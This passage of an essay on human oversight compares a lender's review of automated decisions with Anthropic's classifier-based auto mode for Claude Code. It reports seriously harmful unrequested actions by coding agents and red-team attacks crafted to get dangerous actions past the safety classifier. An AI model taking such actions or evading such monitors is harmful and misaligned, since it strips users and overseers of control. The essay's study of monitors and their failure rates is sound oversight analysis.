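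The clinicians also withheld needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. The lender should therefore not assume that reviewers will judge a file marked "no recommendation" as they would an ordinary file.

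The lender could also use its 40 hours to check the *system*. Its reviewers have time for 200 proper reviews a week, and a random sample of that size should contain about 10 errors. Suppose the lender lets them suspend the system whenever they find 17 or more. If the error rate stays at 5%, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once every 42 weeks. If a faulty update doubles the error rate, the reviewers will have about a 79% chance of stopping the system in the first week, provided they recognise the errors they see.

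Sampling does little for individual applicants, because 40 of the week's 50 errors fall outside the sample. The lender would also need to make appeals easy, perhaps by showing applicants, in each rejection letter, the income and debts it had on record so they can spot mistakes.

### Replacing approvals with automated checks

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking many users of Claude Code to approve each action. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks every action before it runs. The classifier allows actions that appear safe and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In October the company said it would extend the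 default to most Claude apps on the same plans.

The classifier stopped far more of the seeded commands than people did, which is the argument for the change. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Auto mode adds a check for people who had already given the agent very broad permissions, such as running any Python code, because it sets those permissions aside.

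Under manual approval, users could refuse any command for a reason no classifier could know, such as a colleague's unsaved work. In auto mode, they lose that chance unless they switch back or the software asks. Anthropic lets users change modes and lets administrators turn auto mode off, so people still have authority, but someone who never opens the settings will rarely use it.

The check is also a fallible model. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with dangerous actions designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. If the agent and the classifier misunderstand a situation for the same reason, the classifier adds little protection. A check that works differently may be safer. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where each file's contents came from and compares this with the user's instructions.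 When it could block actions, one agent carried out 5.0% of unsafe actions, down from 43.3%.

Returning hard cases to a person does not fully solve this. The model in Yan's experiment referred every excessive action to a person, and people approved 46% of them.

On balance, Anthropic's decision is reasonable for routine work, where the alternative was a stream of approval requests that few people read. It is harder to justify for rare actions with severe consequences, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Openly replacing the user's approval with a classifier also makes responsibility clearer. A company can blame a user who clicked "approve", but that excuse is weaker when its own classifier let the action through.

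The lender could similarly replace its reviewers with software that checks the system's data against the documents in the file, for example to find severance letters from applicants recorded as having no income. It would still need staff with the power to change a decision when someone challenges it, and in the EU it would need a legal basis for automated decisions.

### Describing what remains

Whatever the organisation chooses, it has to describe the resulting control accurately, because people can't judge how strong a control is from how it feels to use. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, although one group stopped far fewer excessive actions than the others. False assurance is also harder to defend when it concerns a safeguard than when it concerns a harmless placebo setting.

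If the lender moves to sampling, it can no longer write that a member of staff confirms every decision. It could write: "Software decides your application. Staff check 200 of every 1,000 decisions, chosen at random. If you think yours is wrong, a person who can change it will review it." If it keeps the full review, it should say how long a review usually takes and publish the latest catch rate. Disclosing this may reduce trust less than managers fear, since people in the earlier fairness experiment still preferred an openly weak review to none.

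Users who hold a control also need to know its limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature as a preview, warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intentions were unclear, and might block harmless ones. This is more useful than calling the feature "safer" because it helps users tell when to pay attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should also show whether an action can be undone.

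### When to test again

The lender should test a repaired review on old files before relying on it, then again with seeded errors in live work. It should repeat the test after each major update to the system and after a change in caseload, staff or what reviewers see on screen. Because skill and attention may fade even if nothing else changes, the lender could keep seeding a few errors every week after the test ends. An automated check is easier to retest, since the lender can run hundreds of known errors and correct cases through it after every update.

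Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is no substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose code sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. The lender's wrongful rejections are hidden in the same way.

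The lender should decide before the new test what it will do if the reviewers fail again. Otherwise it can keep trying more training courses while the 50 errors a week continue and it still promises in its letters that someone has checked.
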